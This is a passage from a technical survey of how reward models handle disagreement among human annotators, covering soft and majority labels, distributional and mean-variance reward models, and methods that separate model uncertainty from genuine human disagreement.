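Artificial responses cause a different problem. For *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote one response that met a user's known needs and another that deliberately ignored them. Human evaluators gave the responses that met those needs average helpfulness scores of 4.89 to 4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the others, so a model could pick many of the intended responses by general quality. The best model picked the intended response up to 75.9% of the time without seeing the user's profile. Methods designed for personalization, which Ma and colleagues built on a smaller model, reached at most 67.6%.

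### What two labels from one person can correct

Information about annotators is also useful for training a single model for everyone. Suppose half of the annotators prefer A by 2 points and the other half are indifferent. The average gap is 1, but together they choose A 69% of the time, which standard direct preference optimization interprets as a gap of 0.80. Shirali and colleagues reduce this error by adding a term for how much the gap varies between people:

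P(A chosen) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V

Here σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative, m is the average gap and V is its variance across people. Standard direct preference optimization leaves out the second term. Shirali and colleagues describe adding it as a first-order correction.

Estimating V requires pairs of labels from the same person. A second model learns from these pairs to predict how likely one person is to make two particular choices. For a single comparison, let J₁ be the chance that the same person chooses A both times, and J₂ the chance that they choose A and then B. Then

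V ≈ (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(m)²

The sum J₁ + J₂ is the preference rate, so the numerator is the variance between people in their chance of choosing A. In the example, J₁ is 0.513 and J₂ is 0.178, so this variance is 0.036. The corrected estimate of the average gap is 1.01, close to the true value of 1.

The two labels can come from different comparisons, so nobody has to judge the same pair twice, but the second model must then generalize well enough to predict what would happen if someone did. The correction also works poorly when some preferences are very strong, because strengthening them further hardly changes people's choices.

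Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only on a toy problem with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. The correction shifted the model away from middling responses and toward those with the highest average reward.

### Consistency against efficiency

If every type of user labels every comparison, a training method can be consistent, meaning that it finds the right answer given enough data. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing B are e raised to the sum of each type's reward gap between A and B. The logarithm of these odds, divided by the number of types, is the average gap. Shirali and colleagues build a training loss on this fact, but the loss uses only unanimous comparisons.

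In the earlier example about summaries, two of the three types of reader prefer medium to short by 1 point, and the other prefers short by 3. All three make the same choice only 9% of the time. When they do, they choose short 73% of the time, and the calculation gives the true average gap, a third of a point in favor of short. The consistent method therefore gets the direction right, while standard training on all the labels slightly favors medium, but it discards 91% of the comparisons to do so.

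Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types of user, this waste is unavoidable for methods like direct preference optimization, whose loss depends on the responses only through the language model's probabilities. Any consistent loss of this kind must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. In their experiment with a language model, they repeated each comparison with simulated users until all three agreed. Real readers like those in the summary example would need about 11 rounds per comparison on average.

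A developer can avoid the conflict by training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the data. This is consistent and uses every label, but it requires more compute and storage. It also depends on accurate individual or group rewards, which Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest may be difficult to learn.

### Few labels, new people and privacy

With few labels per person, a flexible model can memorize people's choices without learning their tastes. On Community Alignment, the corrected version of LoRe was 99.5% accurate on its training data but only 61% accurate on new comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues also tried adapting their model to 60 new people. The shared weights alone were 66.6% accurate, compared with 65.4% after adapting to five comparisons per person and 66.1% after 50. A developer could therefore start new people with the shared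 weights and switch to personal weights only if those better predict the person's held-out choices.

A model with a separate head or vector for each annotator has none for someone who wasn't in its training data. The developer can use the population average or the person's demographics instead, or ask the person to make a few choices. Most chatbot users were never annotators, so a personalized system needs some information from users themselves, such as past choices or a stated preference for short answers.

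Collecting information about annotators can reduce their privacy. Their choices between responses about abortion or immigration can reveal their politics, and demographics can identify people on a small panel. Most of these models need only a random ID that links a person's labels. The paired-label correction needs even less, because a developer can store the labels in pairs and delete the IDs. Learning one person's weights requires a longer linked record, which reveals more about them.

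## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

An annotator-conditioned model requires a record of who made each judgment, which is often missing. The text of a comparison can still show how divided people are likely to be. If one response contains an obvious error, most annotators will pick the other. If a vague question gets one short answer and one long answer, they will probably split. A model can learn such patterns from anonymous labels on many similar comparisons, though it can't predict which annotators will take which side.

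### Majority labels, individual labels and soft labels

Suppose ten annotators judge the compound-interest comparison and seven choose A. A developer can train on the majority label (A), on all ten labels, or on a soft label of 0.7. If q is the model's predicted chance of A, the three log losses are

Majority label: −log q

All ten labels: −7 log q − 3 log(1 − q)

Soft label: −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

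The first loss is lowest at q = 1, and the other two are lowest at q = 0.7. The loss for all ten labels is ten times the soft-label loss, so the two methods differ mainly when some comparisons have more labels than others and therefore count for more in the loss that sums over every label.

Majority labels exaggerate agreement even if each comparison has only a few annotators. If 70% of people would choose A on each of many similar comparisons, the majority of a three-person panel will choose A 78% of the time, and the majority of a five-person panel will do so 84% of the time. A model trained on these majorities learns 78% or 84% instead of 70%, so adding annotators per comparison makes it more overconfident.

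*Judging with Confidence* (2025) shows that a soft label from m independently drawn annotators has a variance of p(1−p)/m, where p is the underlying preference rate. With four annotators and p = 0.7, the standard error is 0.23, so the model has to learn p from many similar comparisons.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared these targets on 10,000 small images that many people had sorted into ten categories. It also tested drawing one person's label at random for each image on every pass through the data, and proved that this has the same expected loss as soft labels. The log loss on people's labels for new images was 0.728 with majority labels, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.505 with randomly drawn ones. Accuracy at predicting the most popular category varied much less, from 85.7% to 87.0%, so majority labels mainly worsened predictions of how people's labels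 were split across categories.

The evidence from preference data is less consistent. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry models on soft labels and on majority labels, then tested them on a separate set of human choices between chatbot responses. With training data from MultiPref, the average squared error was 0.234 for soft labels and 0.275 for majority labels. The majority-label model did worse than always predicting 50%, which would score 0.25. With HelpSteer2, majority labels did better, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.248 for soft labels.

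### Standard models on divided comparisons

A Bradley-Terry model can represent a split among annotators only by shrinking the gap between two responses' scores. Zhang and colleagues, who compiled the ten causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, tested whether reward models shrink the gap. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on either majority labels or all labels, and also tested two public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters.

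If the gaps shrank on divided comparisons, a small gap would be a warning sign. The researchers tested whether smaller gaps predicted that annotators had significantly preferred opposite responses, using AUC (also called AUROC), where chance is 0.5. The models they trained scored between 0.438 and 0.489, and the two public models scored 0.494 and 0.400.

Part of the reason may be that gaps are also small when annotators agree on a tie. But gaps were also large when annotators were divided. For a model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided and 0.86 when most called a tie.

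Training on every label made the models less confident but no better at identifying disagreement among annotators. On MultiPref comparisons with an agreed winner, the average probability the model gave to its preferred response fell from 79% to 67%. On agreed ties, it fell from 66% to 58%.

### A mean and a spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023 to represent hidden context explicitly. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response across different annotators, purposes or criteria.

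In the mean-variance version, the score of response A follows a normal distribution with mean m_A and standard deviation s_A, and likewise for B. If the two scores are independent, their difference is also normal. Its mean is m_A − m_B, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. An annotator chooses A when the difference is above zero, so

P(A chosen) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Training minimizes log loss, as it does for a standard reward model.

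A response's spread affects its predicted win rates against other responses. Suppose responses A and B both have a mean of 1, but A's standard deviation is 3 and B's is 0.5. A weaker response, C, has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The model predicts that annotators will prefer A to B half the time, B to C 99.8% of the time, and A to C only 74% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model that gave A and B equal scores would predict the same win rate against C for both.

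The categorical version replaces the normal curve with a fixed list of possible scores and predicts a probability for each. The chance of choosing A is the probability that A has the higher score, plus half the probability that the scores are equal. It can represent two camps by putting half of the probability on a low score and half on a high one.

### Comparisons alone cannot set the scale

In the mean-variance model, a preference rate of 70% fits means of 0.74 and 0 with standard deviations of 1, because 0.74/1.41 is 0.52 and Φ(0.52) is 0.70. Doubling both means and both standard deviations gives 1.48/2.83, which is also 0.52. The factor of two cancels in every comparison, so no amount of comparison data can show whether the standard deviations are 1 or 2. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the preference rates unchanged.

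Fang and colleagues state both results for a whole dataset, but the problem is worse when annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. A sufficiently flexible model could double the numbers for only one prompt without changing any prediction, so its spreads would not show which prompts are more divisive.

Many datasets also have only two responses per prompt, and a single preference rate can't determine two means and two standard deviations. The model has to infer the rest from similar prompts, so its estimates depend partly on which prompts it treats as similar.

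### A dataset with two objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained models on each half and on the combined data, without recording which objective each label followed.

They summarized each model with

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a response)

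A low r² means hidden context accounts for much of the variation in scores. Doubling every mean and standard deviation multiplies all the variances used to compute r² by four, so r² doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores.

| Training data | r², mean-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, objective not recorded | 0.53 | 0.41 |

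Both versions showed more hidden context in the combined data. But they gave quite different r² values for the same data, so r² is better for comparing datasets under one model than as an absolute measure of disagreement.

The researchers then used the spread to make the reward model more cautious. They compared responses by the 1st percentile of their predicted scores instead of the mean. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. Such an answer can score well on helpfulness and very badly on harmlessness. With the change, the categorical model preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, down from 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer on 25.1%. These figures describe the reward models' scores, since the researchers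 didn't train a chatbot with them.

Penalizing spread can also suppress answers that help a minority. Suppose information about the Pell Grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to everyone else. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 4.4, so a mean-variance model's normal curve has a 1st percentile of about −9, although nobody values the information below −1. Because the curve is symmetric, the large benefit to some students also stretches its lower tail. A categorical model with the right probabilities would give a 1st percentile of −1.

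### Predicting which comparisons divide people

Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-variance model to use more of what annotators reported. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. They trained the model to match the share of annotators in each category. They also trained a categorical model on HelpSteer2's individual ratings from 1 to 5.

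The fixed cutoffs set the scale of the scores. If the mean difference is 1 and its standard deviation is 1, the model predicts that 24% of annotators will call a tie and 31% will significantly prefer A. Doubling both numbers leaves the chance that A has the higher score at 84%, but predicted ties fall to 12% and significant preferences for A rise to 60%.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
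|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Original mean-variance | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Revised mean-variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Categorical, five ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The revised model detects some division without losing accuracy, but 0.615 is a weak signal. Strongly divided comparisons make up 11% of MultiPref. If the model's warning scores are normally distributed with the same spread for divided and other comparisons, and a developer flags the top 11%, about 19% of the flagged comparisons would be truly divided. These flags could help the developer decide where to collect more labels, but they would be a poor reason to discard data.

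Even a perfect model would score below 1, because each comparison has only a few annotators. When 70% of people prefer A, four random annotators all choose the same response 25% of the time, and the test would count the comparison as agreed.

The cutoffs also assume that annotators mean the same thing by "significantly better". *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* found that in HelpSteer3, a later dataset of the same kind, when annotators agreed, another annotator was more likely to agree with them if their judgments were stronger. But a strong judgment could reflect either a large difference between the responses or unusually little noise, and the data don't show which.

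### Quantile and diffusion models

Other models learn a spread from ratings of single responses, which already have a scale. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) predicts several percentiles of the ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. To train the 10th percentile, for example, the loss penalizes a prediction above the actual rating nine times as heavily as one equally far below it, so the best prediction has 10% of ratings below it.

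The method then averages the same percentile across qualities, which can hide a conflict between them. If everyone rates a response 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, weighting the two equally gives a score of 5 at every percentile. The final spread is zero, even though annotators who care about different qualities would disagree completely about the response.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, predict a distribution of scores without assuming it has a particular shape. Their model gradually refines random noise into a score, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of possible scores.

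They compared these samples with individual HelpSteer2 ratings. For helpfulness, the samples formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were at most one point apart, and for 63.2% of responses that received both low and high ratings. Using separate clusters to predict disagreement gives an AUROC of about 0.63, close to the older categorical model's 0.648. The two tests aren't equivalent, because this one uses single responses and leaves out those with intermediate disagreement.

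The model adapted its predictions to individual responses. On the five-point helpfulness scale, the average distance between its scores and the human ratings was 0.80 points, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that predicted the dataset's overall distribution for every response. For correctness, the model beat the baseline on this measure but was slightly worse on two other measures.

A model can rank responses correctly by how much people disagree about them and still greatly underestimate the disagreement. For example, it might predict a 95/5 split where people divide 70/30, and a 99/1 split where they divide 90/10. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore measures both the ranking and the amount of disagreement.

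### Fixing the scale with anchors

Fang and colleagues add two questions about each response on its own, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is excellent. They call the answers anchor labels. If q₁ and q₂ are the shares of scores above a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂, the mean and standard deviation follow from

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂))

m = t₁ + s × Φ⁻¹(q₁)

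If the thresholds are −1 and 1, a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 passes the low threshold 97.7% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. If the mean and standard deviation both double, the rates become 93.3% and 69.1%. The two thresholds therefore let us tell these cases apart, which we can't do from comparisons. They also put responses to different prompts on the same scale.

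The anchors came from an existing reward model or from AI judges, and the thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of their scores. For a mean-variance model with 8 billion parameters trained on MultiPref, adding the anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 78.3% to between 80.7% and 83.1%. After training on HelpSteer2, the anchors made little difference, and accuracy was 88.2% without them and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them. On the separate set of human choices, accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points in every case.

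These gains may come from copying a stronger judge rather than from fixing the scale. The reward model that supplied one set of anchors scored 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, and the experiments didn't include a Bradley-Terry model trained with the same extra labels.

The anchor labels also contain little information about human disagreement. Each source gave each response a single score, so a response's labels don't include any split between people. Any spread learned from them partly reflects how hard that source's scores are to predict. The method recovered the true spreads in a simulation, but the researchers had drawn each response's anchor labels from its true distribution of scores. They didn't test the spreads learned from the real datasets against actual disagreement among annotators.

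Asking several people the two anchor questions would be more direct, but people use rating scales differently, as they did in the emoji study. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected aesthetic judgments, the share of ratings at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. A developer could correct for these habits by having the same people all rate a few of the same responses.

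### AI judges on divided comparisons

AI judges can be as decisive as standard reward models. Zhang and colleagues had an AI judge compare responses from MultiPref, with the option of declaring a tie. It named a winner in 73.1% of comparisons where annotators agreed on the winner, 76.0% where they were strongly divided, and 42.6% where they agreed on a tie. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 64.6%, 65.0% and 51.9%. The judge could partly detect when two responses were equally good, but not when annotators were divided.

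On divided comparisons where one response complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge preferred the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When the request was ambiguous, it gave responses that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for responses that asked the user to clarify. A benchmark scored this way penalizes a developer for choosing a reasonable policy that the judge scores lower.

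The researchers used their categorical model to look for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Among the 50 prompts it rated most divisive, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and 8 were ambiguous. They recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. They didn't check 50 random prompts for comparison, so it's unclear how much the model improved the search.

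Disagreements on individual comparisons can also cancel out in a benchmark's overall ranking. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), experts and crowdworkers favored opposite responses in about one in eleven comparisons from part of MultiPref, but both groups ranked the six language models in the same order. This averaging doesn't help a reward model, because reinforcement learning uses its score for each response.

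Newer models' answers reflect some human disagreement when the models can mark a question as hard. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), every model chose "Unknown/Hard to Say" more often when three annotators split two to one than when they were unanimous, and more often still when all three gave different answers. But the annotators had the same three options as the models, so every three-way split included one annotator who chose "Unknown/Hard to Say", and the models may have been responding to difficulty rather than to opposing views.

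### What a close score or a wide spread can mean

Two comparisons can have the same preference rate of 50% but different spreads of scores. In the first, the responses are almost identical, and their scores have equal means and standard deviations of 0.1. In the second, one response is short and the other long, and their scores have equal means and standard deviations of 2. A Bradley-Terry model gives both comparisons a score gap of zero. With the cutoffs for ties and significant preferences, the mean-variance model predicts almost 100% ties in the first comparison. In the second, it predicts that only 14% of annotators will call a tie and 60% will significantly prefer one response or the other.

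If annotators all call two responses tied, the developer can use either one, but if they split evenly, the model might ask how much detail the user wants. Both cases get a soft label of 0.5 when each tie counts as half a vote for each side. Fang and colleagues counted ties this way and then dropped every comparison at exactly 0.5, which removed the even splits along with the unanimous ties. Recording the number of ties separately would keep the two cases distinct.

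Separate spreads for A and B don't show whether the same people like both. Suppose half of the annotators rate A at 5 and B at 1, and the other half do the reverse. A categorical model that treats the two scores as independent correctly predicts that A wins half the time if ties are split evenly, but it also predicts ties in half of all judgments, when there are none. Zhang's mean-variance model allows the two scores to rise and fall together during training, but not to move in opposite directions as they do here. Ratings of both responses by the same person would show how the scores are related.

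A wide predicted spread also doesn't show why it is wide. Any of the causes of disagreement covered so far can widen it, and so can a lack of training data, although distributional preference learning isn't designed to measure the latter.

In the experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness, r² was higher when each objective had its own model, which shows how more information can narrow down the cause. A developer could also add the user's purpose or the annotator's identity to the input and check how much the predicted spread shrinks on new comparisons. The scale has to stay fixed, because otherwise the spread could shrink only because all the scores did.

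## Telling model ignorance from human disagreement

A reward model that predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer response A to response B may have learned that people split evenly, or it may have been trained on too little relevant data to predict which one they prefer. The first kind of uncertainty is aleatoric and the second is epistemic, and the prediction alone doesn't distinguish them. The most common way to separate them is to train several models and check whether their predictions agree.

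### Comparing several models

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, usually with different random seeds and sometimes on different samples of the data. The models should give similar answers when the data determine the answer, but random differences in training should lead them to different answers when the data don't.

The standard calculation uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. A predicted chance p has entropy H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). With natural logarithms this is 0.69 for an even split and 0 for a certain outcome. If the members predict p₁ to p_K, and their average prediction is p̄, then

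H(p̄) = average of H(p_k) + [H(p̄) − average of H(p_k)]

The left side is the total uncertainty. Researchers read the first term on the right as aleatoric and the term in brackets as epistemic.

| Members' predictions | Total | Read as aleatoric | Read as epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predict 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half predict 0.05, half predict 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| All predict 0.84, but the true rate is 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

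In the first row, every member predicts that people will split evenly. In the second, each member gives one answer nearly all the probability, but the members are evenly split on which answer that is, so more data should help.

The third row shows how the method can fail when the members learn from the majority labels of five-person panels, which turn a true rate of 70% into 84%. With enough data, every member predicts 0.84. The calculated epistemic uncertainty is then zero, although every member is off by 14 points. The calculated human disagreement is also too low, falling below 0.61, the entropy of a 70/30 split. Adding more members trained on the same labels would repeat the error. The decisive scores that Zhang and colleagues found on divided comparisons suggest that this can happen in practice.

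*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes an ensemble in which each reward model has its own coherent viewpoint, and the split among the models should match the split among people. In such an ensemble, the second row would instead describe two groups of people who firmly disagree, and more data wouldn't resolve their disagreement. The formula can't show which reading is right, because that depends on how the developer trained the ensemble's members.

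### Reward models trained in the same way

Reward models can differ noticeably even when nothing but chance separates them. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models independently on the same data with the same settings. They then scored the responses in RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20 and calculated the variance across the ten models:

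| Part of RewardBench | Average variance of the better response's score | Average variance of the gap between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4.71 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Much of this variation doesn't affect comparisons, because one model may score everything higher than another. On reasoning tasks the models gave nearly the same score gaps between responses, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, but on chat tasks the gaps differed by much more. The experiment didn't measure human disagreement on these comparisons, so it can't show whether the chat gaps varied because people were divided or because the training data left more to chance.

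*RewardUQ* (ETH Zurich, February 2026) compared four ways to estimate a reward model's epistemic uncertainty. Two were ensembles, one with several small output networks on a shared language model and one with several lightweight adapters that adjust the whole model. The third switched off random parts of the network at prediction time, and the fourth calculated the uncertainty of a single linear output layer. Each method gives a response a score and a range around it, and a prediction about which of two responses is better counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap.

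This test can give the wrong result when an ensemble member's scores all shift by the same amount. Suppose one member scores A and B at 12 and 10, and another scores them at 8 and 6. Both favor A by 2 points, but A's range of 8 to 12 overlaps B's range of 6 to 10, so the test counts the prediction as unconfident. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensembles with a penalty that keeps scores centered on zero, which it calls crucial and often overlooked.

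No method was best throughout. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to their greater overconfidence. In the two model sizes examined for calibration, predicted preference rates differed on average from observed ones by less than 0.1, and observed rates fell outside the predicted bounds by an average of less than 0.01. The second result is weak evidence by itself, because bounds of 0 and 1 would contain any observed rate.

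These tests also can't distinguish model ignorance from human disagreement. RewardBench records one preferred response for each comparison, so researchers can check a predicted rate only by pooling comparisons with similar predictions. If the model predicts a 70% preference for response A throughout a group, it passes whether people split 70/30 on every comparison or everyone prefers A on 70% of the comparisons and B on the rest.

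*RewardUQ* treats all uncertainty about a score as epistemic, because the Bradley-Terry model gives each response one fixed score and places all the randomness in the annotator's choice. If two responses' scores differ by 0.85, the resulting 70/30 split in annotators' choices is aleatoric, and any uncertainty about that difference is epistemic.

This division follows from the model's assumptions and wouldn't hold if scores varied between people. People whose score gaps between A and B are very different can still choose A 70% of the time overall. With enough of their labels, every member of a Bradley-Terry ensemble would estimate a gap of 0.85, and the members' agreement wouldn't show that people differ.

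### Why the two estimates rise and fall together

In practice, the two estimates tend to rise and fall together, though a comparison could be high on one and low on the other if they measured separate things. In *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026) tested four standard methods on five text datasets. The rank correlation between the two estimates, where 1 means that they order the examples identically, ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. They also cite a benchmark of nineteen methods in which the correlation was at least 0.78.

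The two estimates tend to rise and fall together mainly because they come from the same predictions. This is easiest to see with variance, which divides in the same way as entropy. If the members' average prediction is 0.95, the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475, so neither part can exceed that. If the average is 0.5, the total is 0.25, so both parts can be large. At any fixed average, one part can grow only if the other shrinks. But averages differ widely between comparisons, which tends to raise or lower both parts at once.

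Some of the correlation may also be real, because divided opinion makes a preference rate harder to estimate. Ten labels give a standard error of 0.16 when people split 50/50 and 0.07 when they split 95/5. Predictions from models trained on different samples of labels will therefore vary more for the 50/50 comparison, which correctly reflects the greater uncertainty about its preference rate.

A high correlation still makes it hard for a developer to collect more data on poorly learned comparisons while leaving alone those on which people truly disagree, because nearly the same comparisons will rank highest on both measures.

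### A separate output for each kind of uncertainty

Mukherjee and colleagues train a separate output, or head, for each kind of uncertainty. The two heads share a frozen language model but no trainable parameters. One predicts how much annotators disagree, and the other predicts the size of the model's errors. The correlation between their predictions was 0.05 to 0.08.

The researchers acknowledge that low correlation doesn't prove that the heads measure the right things, since two random numbers are uncorrelated too. The training also penalized correlation between the heads. Without that penalty, the correlation on one dataset was between 0.12 and 0.23, still far below that of the standard methods.

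The target for the epistemic head is a more serious concern because it is the distance between the model's prediction and a single correct label. This distance is larger for more evenly divided examples, even when the model has nothing left to learn about them. A model that correctly predicts a 70/30 split is 0.3 away from a label of 1, and one that correctly predicts an even split is 0.5 away.

The best evidence for separate heads comes from ambiguous questions. The researchers sorted questions into low, medium and high ambiguity by the spread of answers in a text corpus. On the highly ambiguous questions, the epistemic head ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 65% of the time. An ordinary ensemble did so 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

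Mukherjee and colleagues also used the two heads to sort 500 questions into four groups: trust the answer, collect more data, send the question to a person, or abstain. The groups were almost equal in size, while a standard method put 79% of the questions into "trust" or "abstain". But two unrelated scores, each split near its median, would also produce groups of similar size. The groups' accuracy doesn't show that the two heads sort questions better either, because the ranking was the same with both methods: questions sent to a person had the highest accuracy, followed by "trust", "collect more data" and "abstain".

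*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, applies a related design to preference labels. Its "credal disjoint-head model" is named after credal sets, sets of probabilities that are all considered plausible, such as every preference rate between 0.6 and 0.8. The model learns the population's average preference and a measure of how much preferences vary, and training updates the two along separate paths.

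The paper's first test used synthetic data, where the true uncertainties are known. The model ranked comparisons by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than the baseline did, and its aleatoric estimates were as good as the baseline's. The second test used comparisons on which annotators disagreed, drawn from HelpSteer3, whose preference dataset has more than 40,000 human-annotated samples (*HelpSteer3-Preference*). On this data, the model separated the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, which were tightly linked in the baseline. This is weaker evidence than the synthetic result, because the true uncertainties of real comparisons are unknown and the estimates could have become less linked without becoming more accurate.

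The paper suggests using the two estimates to choose between adding annotators and preserving the disagreement. Suppose three of five annotators choose A on one comparison and 60 of 100 do on another. The observed rate is 60% for both, but the standard error is 0.22 for the first and 0.05 for the second. The first needs more annotators, while the second is measured well enough that a soft label could preserve the split. In a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators, the rule's choices went in the predicted direction. But the rule doesn't identify why people disagree, so a well-measured split could come from a confusing instruction that the developer should fix.

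### Two labels on the same comparison

A second human label can reveal an error that an ensemble misses because all its members share it. Suppose a reward model predicts a 0.7 probability that people prefer A for every comparison in a large group, but the true rate is 0.9 in half of the comparisons and 0.5 in the other half. Overall, 70% of the labels favor A, as predicted, so one label per comparison doesn't reveal the error.

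Now suppose that two randomly chosen people judge each comparison. If the preference rate is p, both choose A with probability p². This is 0.81 in one half of the group and 0.25 in the other, which averages 0.53. If every comparison had a rate of 0.7, both people would choose A only 49% of the time. The excess of 0.04 is the variance that the model missed:

P(both choose A) − P(A)² = E[p²] − (E[p])² = Var(p)

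Each true rate is 0.2 away from the prediction, which accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of the 0.21 variance of a single label in this group. The other 0.17 would remain even if the model predicted every rate correctly. The algebra is the same as for repeat labels from one annotator, except that the covariance now measures differences between comparisons rather than between people.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. Their model predicts both labels together. For the group above, a well-trained model gives a probability of 0.53 to two As, 0.13 to two Bs and 0.17 to each mixed pair. They then check how much the prediction for the second label changes once the model receives the first. After an A, the chance of another A rises from 0.70 to 0.53/0.70, or 0.757. The missed variance is

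P(A) × [P(A, given that the first label was A) − P(A)] = 0.7 × 0.057 = 0.04

"Experts Don't Cheat" compares a model that sees another person's choice to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. An expert gains nothing by peeking. A model that already predicts the right preference rate can't improve its forecast of one person's choice by seeing another's, because the two choices are independent once the rate is fixed.

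The missed variance, V, also limits how far off the predictions can be. For at least 95% of comparisons, the true rate is within √(V/0.05) of the prediction. This bound is conservative, since V = 0.04 allows an error of 0.89 even though every prediction in the example is off by only 0.2. To guarantee an error below 0.1 for 95% of comparisons, V would have to be under 0.0005.

### Checking a finished model

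Pairs of labels can also test a model that was trained without them. For a prediction q and one label Y, the expected squared error is p(1−p) + (q−p)², and a single label can't separate the two terms. Multiplying the errors on two independent labels removes the first term:

E[(Y₁ − q)(Y₂ − q)] = (p − q)²

This reveals the error in the ensemble that learned from majority labels, which predicts 0.84 when the true rate is 0.7. Both people choose A 49% of the time, and the product is then 0.0256. They differ 42% of the time, when it is −0.1344, and both choose B 9% of the time, when it is 0.7056. The average is 0.0196, the square of the ensemble's error of 0.14, although the ensemble estimated its epistemic uncertainty as zero. The products vary so much that measuring this average with a standard error of 0.005 would take about 2,100 such comparisons.

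Johnson and colleagues use these products to adjust a model's reported variance. The resulting bounds hold for any pattern of true rates, even if the original model was poorly calibrated.

The researchers tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labeled by at least 50 people who chose from ten categories. With so many labels per image, they could compare each model's predictions with the actual split among people. They also made a harder version with extra categories and scrambled pixels.

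| Method | Error the model expected | Actual error | Expected, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pair prediction, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, network designed for uncertainty | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The errors are squared differences between predicted and actual rates, summed over the categories. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its members' predictions stayed as close together as before. The pair-prediction models' estimates rose with their errors. These models sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty to discourage this.

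Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, later showed how to correct an existing uncertainty estimate. They collect pairs of labels for examples to which a model gives similar predictions and variances. Suppose an ensemble reports an average probability of 0.7 for A and a variance of 0.01 for a group of examples, but both labels favor A 53% of the time. The corrected variance is 0.53 − 0.7², or 0.04. Their method first adds a little random noise to the model's outputs so that the corrections vary smoothly and nearby examples can share data. They prove that the estimation error then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs.

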